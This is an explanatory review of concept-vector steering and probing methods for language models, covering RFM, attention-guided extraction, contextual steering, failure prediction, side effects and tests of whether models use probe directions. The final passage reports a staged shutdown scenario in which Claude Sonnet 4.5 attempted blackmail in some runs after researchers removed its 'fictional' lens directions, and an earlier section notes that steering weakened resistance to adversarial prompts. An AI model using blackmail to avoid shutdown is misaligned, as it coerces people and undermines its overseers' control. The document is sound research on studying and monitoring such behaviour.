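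Other results are individual examples, without measured success rates. Steering Llama with RFM's vectors for Cam Newton made it answer questions about "Newton" with facts about the football player, while linear regression's vectors made it claim that Newton had invented baseball. One answer produced with RFM wrongly gave Isaac Newton's birth year as 1646. The researchers also combined concepts, such as a poetic style and dishonesty, by adding several vectors at once. Earlier work had failed to do this within a single layer.

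Steering can also be gradual. Changing the steering coefficient for the sentiment direction learned from Amazon ratings moved the average rating in generated reviews of 100 items between low and high.

Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. The results for the 512 concepts are not good evidence for this, because the training prompts contain an instruction to show the concept. The model must already be able to follow that instruction for the vector to capture the concept. A fair test would compare steering with the instruction alone. In *AxBench*, prompting did better than steering. The method can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

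### Attention-guided extraction

Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the concepts, training prompts and judging procedure, but changed how they extract the vectors. They start from the premise that only some tokens carry much information about the concept. In an attention layer, each token's attention weights over the tokens available to it add up to 1. If a token at the end of the prompt has only a small weight on the instruction about the concept, it may therefore contain little information about that concept.

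At every block, the original procedure used the marker that closes the header. The new procedure chooses one of the prompt's last four tokens separately for each block. It picks the token whose total attention to the instruction's tokens reaches the highest value in any single training prompt. This change alone raised RFM's score from 49.3% to 78.2%.

Using the marker that opens the header at every block is a simpler change that achieves part of the gain, scoring 61.3%. On fears, this change alone raises the score from 10.3% to 74.5%, so most of the concepts that had looked impossible to steer had a poorly chosen token. However, the best token differs between classes. For moods, the closing marker scores 99.0%, compared with 72.5% for the opening marker.

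The second change replaces the label 1, which every prompt with the instruction had, with

$$y_p = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{instruction}} A_{t,j}(p),$$

where $A_{t,j}(p)$ is the attention that the chosen token $t$ gives to token $j$ in prompt $p$. Prompts without the instruction keep the label 0. If the total attention is 0.5 in one prompt and 0.05 in another, the probe now has to predict a much stronger presence of the concept in the first. These soft labels raised RFM's score from 78.2% to 94.8%.

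The results for all five estimators on Llama-3.1-8B are:

| Estimator | Original token | Attention-guided token | Attention-guided token, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.1% | 74.4% | – |
| Principal component analysis | 40.9% | 73.8% | – |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% | – |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% | 83.5% |

RFM has the highest score in every column, but it leads difference in means by only 3.8 points when both use the attention-guided token. Difference in means scores slightly higher on fears (75.6% against 72.7%). Changing the selection rule to average the attention over prompts, instead of taking the maximum, has a larger effect, lowering RFM to 73.1% and difference in means to 66.3%. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared these rules on the same 512 concepts they use to report success, so the winning rule may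 do a little less well on new concepts.

The last column has no result for difference in means, which, as usually written, can't use soft labels. One could adapt it by averaging the activations of the prompts that contain the instruction, with weights proportional to their attention, and then subtracting the average of the other prompts. Soft labels raised linear regression by 32.7 points, twice as much as they raised RFM, so they might also close much of the gap for difference in means.

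The third part of the method chooses which blocks to steer. For each block, Davarmanesh and colleagues shuffle the chosen token's attention weights 500 times to test whether its attention to the instruction is higher than chance. They then rank the blocks by how often the result is significant. In a test on 25 concepts, steering the top-ranked blocks worked much better than steering the bottom-ranked ones. However, steering all the blocks worked best for Llama-3.1-8B, so the ranking did not contribute to its 94.8% score. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 blocks, steering about 70 worked best, and steering about half worked comparably well. The ranking seems more useful for saving computation or limiting changes to the model than for raising the score.

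All three parts assume that an instruction at the start of the prompt introduces the concept, so they don't directly apply when the labels come from elsewhere, as with the Amazon ratings.

### Are larger models easier to steer?

UC San Diego quotes the *Science* study's finding that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". The later results on the same concepts don't show such a simple pattern. All of these scores use attention-guided tokens:

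| Model | Labels of 0 and 1 | Soft labels | Soft labels, three times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2% | 94.8% | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.0% | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.7% | 83.0% | 85.9% |

With labels of 0 and 1, the older of the two large models ranks first and the newer one ranks last. With soft labels, the small model beats both, even when the large models are given 1,200 training prompts instead of 400. Llama-3.1-70B did worse with soft labels when it had only 400 prompts, so soft labels don't always help.

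These scores may reflect how well the settings suit each model rather than how steerable the model is. The coefficients for the large models cover a narrower range, and a better range might raise their scores. The same caution applies to the original finding, in which the small model scored only 49.3% because of a poor choice of token.

In the forum post, by contrast, larger models were harder to steer. This may be because the steering was meant to make them contradict a fact they had learned. Taking on a mood or a persona doesn't require that, and larger models may be better at playing a role.

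### What the judge measures

The scoring rule is generous because a question counts as a success if any one coefficient works. If each response had an independent 20% chance of a yes from the judge, a question would succeed 74% of the time with six coefficients and 89% with ten. Real attempts are not independent, but someone who must choose one coefficient in advance should expect a lower success rate than the published one.

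The gain from soft labels does not come from trying more coefficients. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested soft labels with ten coefficients and the original labels with six, but when they ran the original labels with all ten, the average stayed at about 78%.

The same check also shows that the scores are noisy. The ten coefficients include the original six, so a best-of-ten score should never be lower than a best-of-six score on the same responses. Yet the score for places fell from 78% to 73%. The responses, the judge's verdicts or something else in the set-up must have changed between the two runs. This makes RFM's 3.8-point lead over difference in means look less secure.

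A response can also get a yes from GPT-4o without being good, because the score has no separate term for coherence or accuracy, and mentioning the right subject can be enough to pass. In an example that Davarmanesh and colleagues give of successful steering, a model steered towards the fear of bacteria names tapeworms, which are animals. A model steered towards being a number theorist uses an expert's vocabulary to ask about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but the question makes little mathematical sense. Both responses are still closer to the concept than the ones they replaced.

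The code experiment had a better check, because the researchers could test whether a program ran. But they tested only programs with the top rating, so they learned how often the judge's ratings were too high, not how often they were too low. 14 successes out of 15 are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%.

### Strength that depends on the context

A fixed coefficient treats a token the same way whether or not it already expresses the concept. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength depend on the activations:

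$$\tilde h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \bigl(c_\ell^\top h_{\ell,t} + b_\ell\bigr)\, d_\ell .$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the concept direction, found as before and then held fixed, while $c_\ell$ and the number $b_\ell$ are learned. For example, suppose the first activation measures how positive the text already is, and that $c_\ell = (-0.5, 0)$ and $b_\ell = 2$. The strength is 2 when the first activation is 0 and falls to 0 when that activation reaches 4, because the text is already positive enough.

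To learn $c_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, Hsu and colleagues take ten prompts with completions that show the desired behaviour. They freeze the language model and adjust only these numbers so that the steered model assigns high probability to the completions. This requires backpropagation through the language model, which the original procedure avoids. It is still faster than trying out coefficients, which requires generating and judging text at each setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, tuning took 195 seconds instead of 3,910.

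They tested the method on 11 tasks and four models, including three of the Llama family and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks included step-by-step mathematics, translation, writing C++ code and avoiding repetition, without any mention of the task in the prompt. Either GPT-5 mini or an exact match with the right answer determined the score on 50 test prompts per task. These are the average scores over all tasks and models:

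| Direction | Fixed strength | Contextual strength |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| Logistic regression | 68.0% | 76.1% |
| Difference in means | 66.6% | 76.4% |
| Random | 28.8% | 61.9% |

At fixed strength, RFM had no advantage over the simpler estimators. With contextual strength, it ranked first or tied for first on all four models and led by about three points on average. Switching from fixed to contextual strength added 8 to 13 points, depending on the estimator.

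The gains are concentrated in a few tasks. With RFM directions, the score for avoiding repetition rose from 58.5% to 93.8%, and for mathematics from 42.0% to 76.0%. The score for changing sentiment rose by only 1.5 points, and for shifting to pompous vocabulary it fell by 4.8. A fixed push seems to be enough to change the style of a whole text, whereas solving a problem step by step requires different words at different points. Contextual strength can also move two parts of the same output in opposite directions. In one example, the model wrote positive text in one field of a structured record and negative text in another.

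In the table, a random direction with learned strengths steers almost as well on average as an RFM direction at fixed strength. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method learns about 131,000 numbers to set the strengths. Much of its success may therefore come from learning when to intervene rather than from the concept direction.

It is less clear whether the use of context explains the difference, because the main comparison changes two things at once. The contextual strength varies with the context and can also differ from block to block, while the fixed strength does neither. Hsu and colleagues also tried an earlier method that varies one overall coefficient with the context, and it did little better than a fixed coefficient. They say this is partly because the method cannot set a separate scale for each block.

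### Steering with a subspace

Both methods above add a multiple of one direction. Conceptors use several at once. From the activations $a_1,\dots,a_n$ of prompts that show a concept, one computes

$$R = \frac1n\sum_i a_i a_i^\top, \qquad C = R\,\bigl(R + \gamma^{-2} I\bigr)^{-1},$$

where the number $\gamma$ controls how selective the result is. Steering multiplies the activations by $C$, usually along with an overall scaling factor, instead of adding a vector to them.

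The matrix $C$ has the same eigenvectors as $R$, but each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda/(\lambda+\gamma^{-2})$, which lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=1$, eigenvalues of 9, 1 and 0.01 become 0.9, 0.5 and about 0.01. Multiplying by $C$ therefore keeps the directions in which the concept's activations are large and nearly removes those in which they are small. A conceptor can represent a concept that occupies a plane, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle.

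A conceptor doesn't solve every problem with a fixed vector. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, the conceptor scales both directions in that plane equally, so it can't turn Thursday into Friday, which would take a rotation. The basic formula for the conceptor matrix $C$ also uses only prompts that show the concept, so $C$ keeps directions that are common to all text. The AGOP uses labels to exclude such directions, and its second and third eigenvectors could also be used to build a subspace for steering. A useful test would compare both subspaces with a single direction on the 512 concepts, using the same tokens for all three methods.

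### Predicting failure

Average scores can hide cases where steering has no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs of these failures in the training activations. He used Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. His vectors are averages of the differences between paired activations, so the results concern difference in means, not RFM.

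The first predictor is the agreement between the individual differences and their average. For example, two concepts might have two training pairs each, with differences $(1, 0.2)$ and $(1,-0.2)$ for the first concept and $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ for the second. Both sets average to $(1,0)$, so they give the same steering vector. But the cosine similarity between each difference and the average is 0.98 for the first concept and 0.32 for the second. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours with high agreement.

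The second predictor is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. Steering was more reliable when they overlapped less. Both predictors come from activations the researcher has already collected, so the researcher could use them to spot a likely failure before generating any text.

Braun concludes that steering vectors fail when a single direction doesn't approximate the behaviour well. That is plausible, but low agreement could also mean that the training pairs differ in many irrelevant ways. The results on attention-guided extraction suggest another possible cause, which is that the activations come from a token that contains little information about the concept. In that case, using activations from a different token could make the same behaviour steerable.

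Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. These produced clearly different directions for the same behaviour, but the directions steered about equally well and mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. The earlier study *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* similarly found that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, and that similar datasets were steerable in two different models. It also found that vectors transfer better between prompts when the model already behaves similarly on both. This is a drawback because people mostly want to use steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

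Success in steering safety-related behaviours seems to depend more on the method. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared five steering methods, not including RFM, on 17 datasets and three models. Strong results depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour.

### Side effects

Steering that successfully changes one behaviour may also change others. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish effects on general abilities, on closely related behaviours, and on those behaviours under unusual or hostile conditions. They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, aiming to stop the models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

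Every method reduced these unnecessary refusals on new requests of the same kind. The models mostly kept their general knowledge, mathematical ability and fluency, though one method lowered one model's score on a knowledge test by 29 points. They also mostly continued to refuse plainly harmful requests. But their resistance to adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, even though the researchers had designed the vectors to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Tests of general ability and plainly harmful requests alone would not have revealed this drop.

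Hsu and colleagues measured a broader kind of interference by steering a model towards one task and testing it on all 11. General instruction-following changed little, whatever the target, but performance on some specialised tasks got much worse. A single broad benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether steering has damaged a model. The 512-concept benchmark doesn't test for this interference, because its questions are only about the concept that researchers are steering towards.

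### Estimator, token, layer and strength

On Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of token matters more than the choice of estimator. RFM's score ranges over 35 points across the four fixed tokens, while the five estimators are within 10 points of each other at the original token. The estimators differ more at good tokens, mainly because linear regression scores lower than the rest. The soft labels added another 17 points to RFM's score. All of these figures use the same generous scoring rule, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single figure.

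Steering strength also affects the results more than the choice between RFM and difference in means, at least on the tasks of Hsu and colleagues. There is less evidence about which layers to steer. Steering the wrong few blocks clearly fails, but steering nearly all of them works about as well as any selection tested.

RFM is still a reasonable default, since it had the highest average with attention-guided tokens and with contextual strength. It beat difference in means by three or four points in both cases, but that lead disappeared when Hsu and colleagues used a fixed strength. Someone with limited time would probably gain more from trying several tokens and strengths with difference in means than from running RFM with the original settings.

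## Do the recovered directions show what the model itself uses?

An RFM probe can detect a concept in a language model's activations, and adding the probe's direction to those activations can change the output. Neither result shows that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. The model uses it only if the activations vary along the direction as the concept varies, later layers respond to this variation, and their response affects what the model does on ordinary text. A probe's accuracy on new prompts is evidence only that the activations vary with the concept.

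### From reading to use

Even that evidence can mislead, because a probe may be accurate by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, among the prompts for the fear of marriage, only the positive ones contained a role-playing instruction. Researchers can rule out a particular correlate only if they think to test for it, using prompts where the correlate and the label disagree.

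A good probe can also give weight to an activation that contains no information about the concept. Suppose $h_1 = c + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is something unrelated, such as the length of the prompt. The best probe is $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $c$, so the top eigenvector of its AGOP is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The concept changes only $h_1$, but the probe also uses $h_2$ to cancel $n$. With enough prompts, the difference in means would give the direction $(1,0)$.

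A probe may also detect information that later layers don't use. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, trained five small transformers on addition modulo 113. In each, they inspected the 25 directions in which the activations between the attention layer and the fully connected layer varied most. They judged roughly by eye that 14 of these 125 directions had no effect on later layers. They think the activations there contain leftover information, which a probe could still detect.

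The eigenvectors of the AGOP raise a different problem. Beaglehole and colleagues describe the top eigenvectors as orthogonal directions relevant to the concept, but they are orthogonal because the AGOP is symmetric, whatever directions the model uses. Suppose a model stores two related properties along $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.87)$, which are 60 degrees apart, and a probe has one output for each. Then

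$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.43\\ 0.43 & 0.75\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The top eigenvector lies halfway between the two directions, 30 degrees from each, and the other eigenvector is 60 degrees from each. The AGOP has found the right plane, but neither eigenvector is a direction in which the model stores anything.

### Steering and removal

Steering is a causal test, because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. But it often pushes the activations further than they would normally go, and its success doesn't show which direction the model itself uses. In Braun's experiments, vectors from different kinds of prompt pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well.

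Removing a direction asks what happens without it. For a unit vector $v$, the new activations are

$$\tilde h = h - (v^\top h)\,v ,$$

which have no component along $v$. To compare the two tests, suppose $h_1$ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and $h_2$ is a copy of $h_1$:

| Later layers compute | Does raising $h_1$ change the output? | Does removing $h_1$ change it? |
|---|---|---|
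| $h_1$ | yes | yes |
| $\max(h_1-10,\,0)$ | yes, with a large push | no |
| $\max(h_1,h_2)$ | yes | no |

With $\max(h_1-10,0)$, steering changes the output, but removing the concept has no effect, which correctly shows that the output doesn't depend on it in ordinary use. With $\max(h_1,h_2)$, the model does use the concept, but removing either copy has no effect because the other remains. An effect from removal is therefore better evidence of reliance than an effect from steering, but finding no effect from removal proves little.

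Removal can also cause damage unrelated to the concept. If the activation along $v$ is normally between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they have never received. Setting it to its average of 5 is safer. Removing other directions of similar size is a useful control, because if the damage comes from disturbing the network in general, removing them should have a similar effect.

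### Concept activation vectors

Another approach is to differentiate the model instead of the probe. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2018 with a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To study stripes, for example, they trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for striped images from those for random images. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, so it is an ordinary probe direction.

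They then took images of a class, such as zebras, and computed the directional derivative

$$S(x) = v_C^\top\,\nabla g\bigl(h(x)\bigr),$$

where $h(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$ and $g$ is the rest of the network, up to the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive. They repeated the procedure with different random images to check that the score differed reliably from one half.

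The average of $S(x)^2$ is $v_C^\top G\, v_C$, where $G$ is the AGOP of the network's own score. The same calculation would work for an RFM concept vector in a language model, and the result would be zero for a direction that later layers do not use. Unlike RFM, this calculation requires backpropagating through the model and choosing an output to differentiate.

TCAV keeps only the sign of each directional derivative, so a slope of 0.001 on every image gives the maximum score. The derivatives measure how the output would respond to a small push along $v_C$. Like steering, they don't show whether the activations normally vary in that direction.

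### The Local Interaction Basis

The Local Interaction Basis takes both into account. It needs no labels, and it looks for all the directions in a layer that matter to the next one. Bushnaq and colleagues first rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated with variance 1, dropping directions that hardly vary. They then compute the Jacobian $\tilde J(x)$ of the next layer's features with respect to the rescaled activations and average over the data:

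$$M = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde J(x_i)^\top \tilde J(x_i).$$

This is an AGOP with the next layer as the predictor. Its eigenvectors form the new basis, and the method drops directions with eigenvalues near zero. The method starts at the final layer and works backwards, so each layer's features are already scaled to reflect their importance when the method reaches the layer below.

Because of the rescaling, a direction's rank depends on how much it varies and how strongly the next layer responds. Suppose three uncorrelated directions affect separate features of the next layer:

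| Direction | Standard deviation | Slope of the next layer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Principal component analysis ranks A first, although the next layer does not use it. The AGOP without rescaling ranks B first, although B hardly varies. The Local Interaction Basis ranks C first.

On modular addition, the basis contained three directions that the network appeared not to use, compared with 14 for principal component analysis. In all five networks, Bushnaq and colleagues could also cut more of the connections between directions across the attention layer without losing accuracy than they could with principal components. Results for the fully connected layer were mixed, and the directions were no easier to interpret than principal components.

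The results were better for small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. In every layer, the method found a single direction that separated the two groups, while principal component analysis spread the distinction over several. The direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932, close to the 0.946 of the network's own output.

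The label "animal" or "vehicle" explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the network might also have used the direction for something else. To check, Bushnaq and colleagues set each photograph's value along it to the average for the correct group, animals or vehicles. The network's accuracy on all ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This change gave the network part of the answer, but it could improve accuracy only if the output depended on the direction in the way they thought.

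The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text. Most of the others that Bushnaq and colleagues examined had no clear meaning, and the basis as a whole was no more interpretable than principal components. They suspect their central assumption was wrong, because a language model may store more features than it has activations, and a basis can't contain that many directions.

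Computing the Jacobians alone took about 24 hours on an A100 graphics card, for a model with roughly a hundredth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B. The method can find a direction nobody thought to label and exclude one that later layers ignore. An RFM probe can't do either, but the benefit for language models has been small so far.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build directions from the model's gradients in another way. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to write, now or later in the text. For layer $\ell$, they compute

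$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

averaged over 1,000 prompts, all token positions $t$ and all later positions $t' \ge t$ (including $t$ itself). Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's final matrix, which turns activations into a score for each token, gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the average gradient of the score for "spider", apart from a final normalisation step.

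This is an average gradient, not an average outer product. If $g$ is the gradient of a token's score in one context and $\bar g$ is its average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[gg^\top] = \bar g\bar g^\top + \mathrm{Cov}(g) .$$

The AGOP on the left includes effects that differ between contexts, while the lens keeps only $\bar g$. If an activation made a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the lens would not detect it. Gurnee and colleagues average because they want directions that make the model ready to output a word in general, without the details of a particular prompt.

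They also compared the Jacobian lens with an older method, the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output. On prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the Jacobian lens showed that step, whereas the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead. This is a fairly direct comparison between learning to predict a model's output and differentiating the model itself.

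Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by swapping pairs of them. For the directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ of two words, they wrote the activations as a combination of $v_s$ and $v_t$ plus a remainder, then exchanged the two coefficients and left the remainder unchanged. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, but it answered 6 after they swapped "spider" for "ant". Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time. Such a swap tests ordinary use better than a large steering push does, because it exchanges amounts already present in the activations.

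### Splitting a probe

In their most relevant experiment, they built a probe for each unspoken concept, such as China, by averaging the activations over prompts that imply it through different clues and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They then split each probe vector into a combination of 25 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance.

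They then used each part separately to swap one concept for another on 90 prompts. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder, which makes up most of the probe, did so 28% of the time, but only 6% when they held the lens coordinates at their original values. So the remainder had little effect on the answer, and most of that effect went through the lens directions.

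The lens has some advantage in this test because its directions are chosen for their effect on words, and the model answers in words. But the swapped concept was not the answer, and swapping the concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. The result also concerns a difference in means, not RFM. Splitting an RFM concept vector in the same way would be a good test of how much of it the model uses.

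Whether the model uses a direction can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, so even a perfect probe for the language could not have shown which task depended on that direction.

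The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. It did show them when the researchers asked how many characters a line contained. The model must have tracked the width in some other form while writing.

### A removal test with a control

Gurnee and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write reflections on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for them. The model then became more honest on tasks where nobody asked for reflections. On a test of whether it would admit to having fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score, where 0 is full admission, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

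Removing 176 lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score back to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. This control makes the result convincing, because general damage should have affected both models. The evidence was weaker on a second benchmark, where the removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

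### Costs and gaps of the lens

Computing $J_\ell$ directly takes one backward pass per prompt for each of the final activations. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 activations, that is about four million passes, but they cover all the layers and the whole vocabulary. Reading a layer then takes one matrix multiplication and no labels. The RFM procedure needs only one forward pass for each of a few hundred prompts, but it must be repeated for every concept.

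The lens has limitations that RFM doesn't. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a fear of marriage has no direction of its own. Gurnee and colleagues propose an extension to phrases. The lens also gives mostly meaningless results in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public, but researchers can apply the method to open models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one.

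### Circles and other shapes

All these methods return directions, but some features can't be represented by a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducibly multi-dimensional if it can't be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. They found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing the activations within the plane of the circle changed the answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so the models use the circles for this kind of arithmetic.

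Several eigenvectors of the AGOP can identify the plane of such a circle. Suppose the seven days lie at equal angles, and a probe has one output per day, whose gradient is the unit vector $u_k$ pointing to that day. Within the plane,

$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{7} u_k u_k^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3.5 & 0\\ 0 & 3.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two equal eigenvalues show that both directions matter equally, but they don't show that the days form a circle. A probe for two unrelated properties, one along each axis, could have the same AGOP. Seeing the shape requires projecting the activations onto the plane and plotting them.

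The number of nonzero eigenvalues doesn't give the number of separate properties either. An angle on a circle is a single quantity, but it takes two directions to represent. In GPT-2 small, for example, the activations along the third and fourth directions of the Local Interaction Basis both rise and fall in waves with a token's position. Together they form part of a helix, but a list of directions presents them as two features.

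The recovered directions also depend on the choice of labels. The average gradient outer product of a linear probe for "Monday" against all other days has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so it can't recover the plane. Beaglehole and colleagues are right that RFM can find a subspace where linear probes with one output can't, but that subspace contains only the directions that help to predict the chosen label.

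### The case for supervised directions

Many researchers use supervised directions without trying to describe the whole mechanism. Scherbakov and colleagues call their approach pragmatic because it covers only concepts that matter for safety, not every feature in the model. Generating the stories for all 1,036 pairs of concepts cost about $500. At the best layer and strength for each model, average steering scores ranged from 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2, on a scale that combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. Beaglehole and colleagues similarly argue that adding their detectors to a running model takes little extra computation, and report that as few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough.

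This is a good argument for many purposes. A monitor needs to flag the right texts, and a steering vector needs to change the output without serious side effects. Researchers can test both without knowing how the model computes its output. A direction that reliably predicts toxic text is useful in a monitor even if the model ignores that direction.

The mechanism matters more when conditions change, because a probe that relies on a correlate of the behaviour may then fail. A direction the model itself uses to produce the behaviour should be more robust, but methods based on the model's gradients aren't guaranteed to find it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using the directions their lens can read.

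Any claim about why a model did something also requires evidence of use. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where an assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", so the model seemed to recognise the scenario as artificial, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After they removed the directions for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. A probe could have detected this recognition, but only removing the directions could show that it was part of why the model behaved well.
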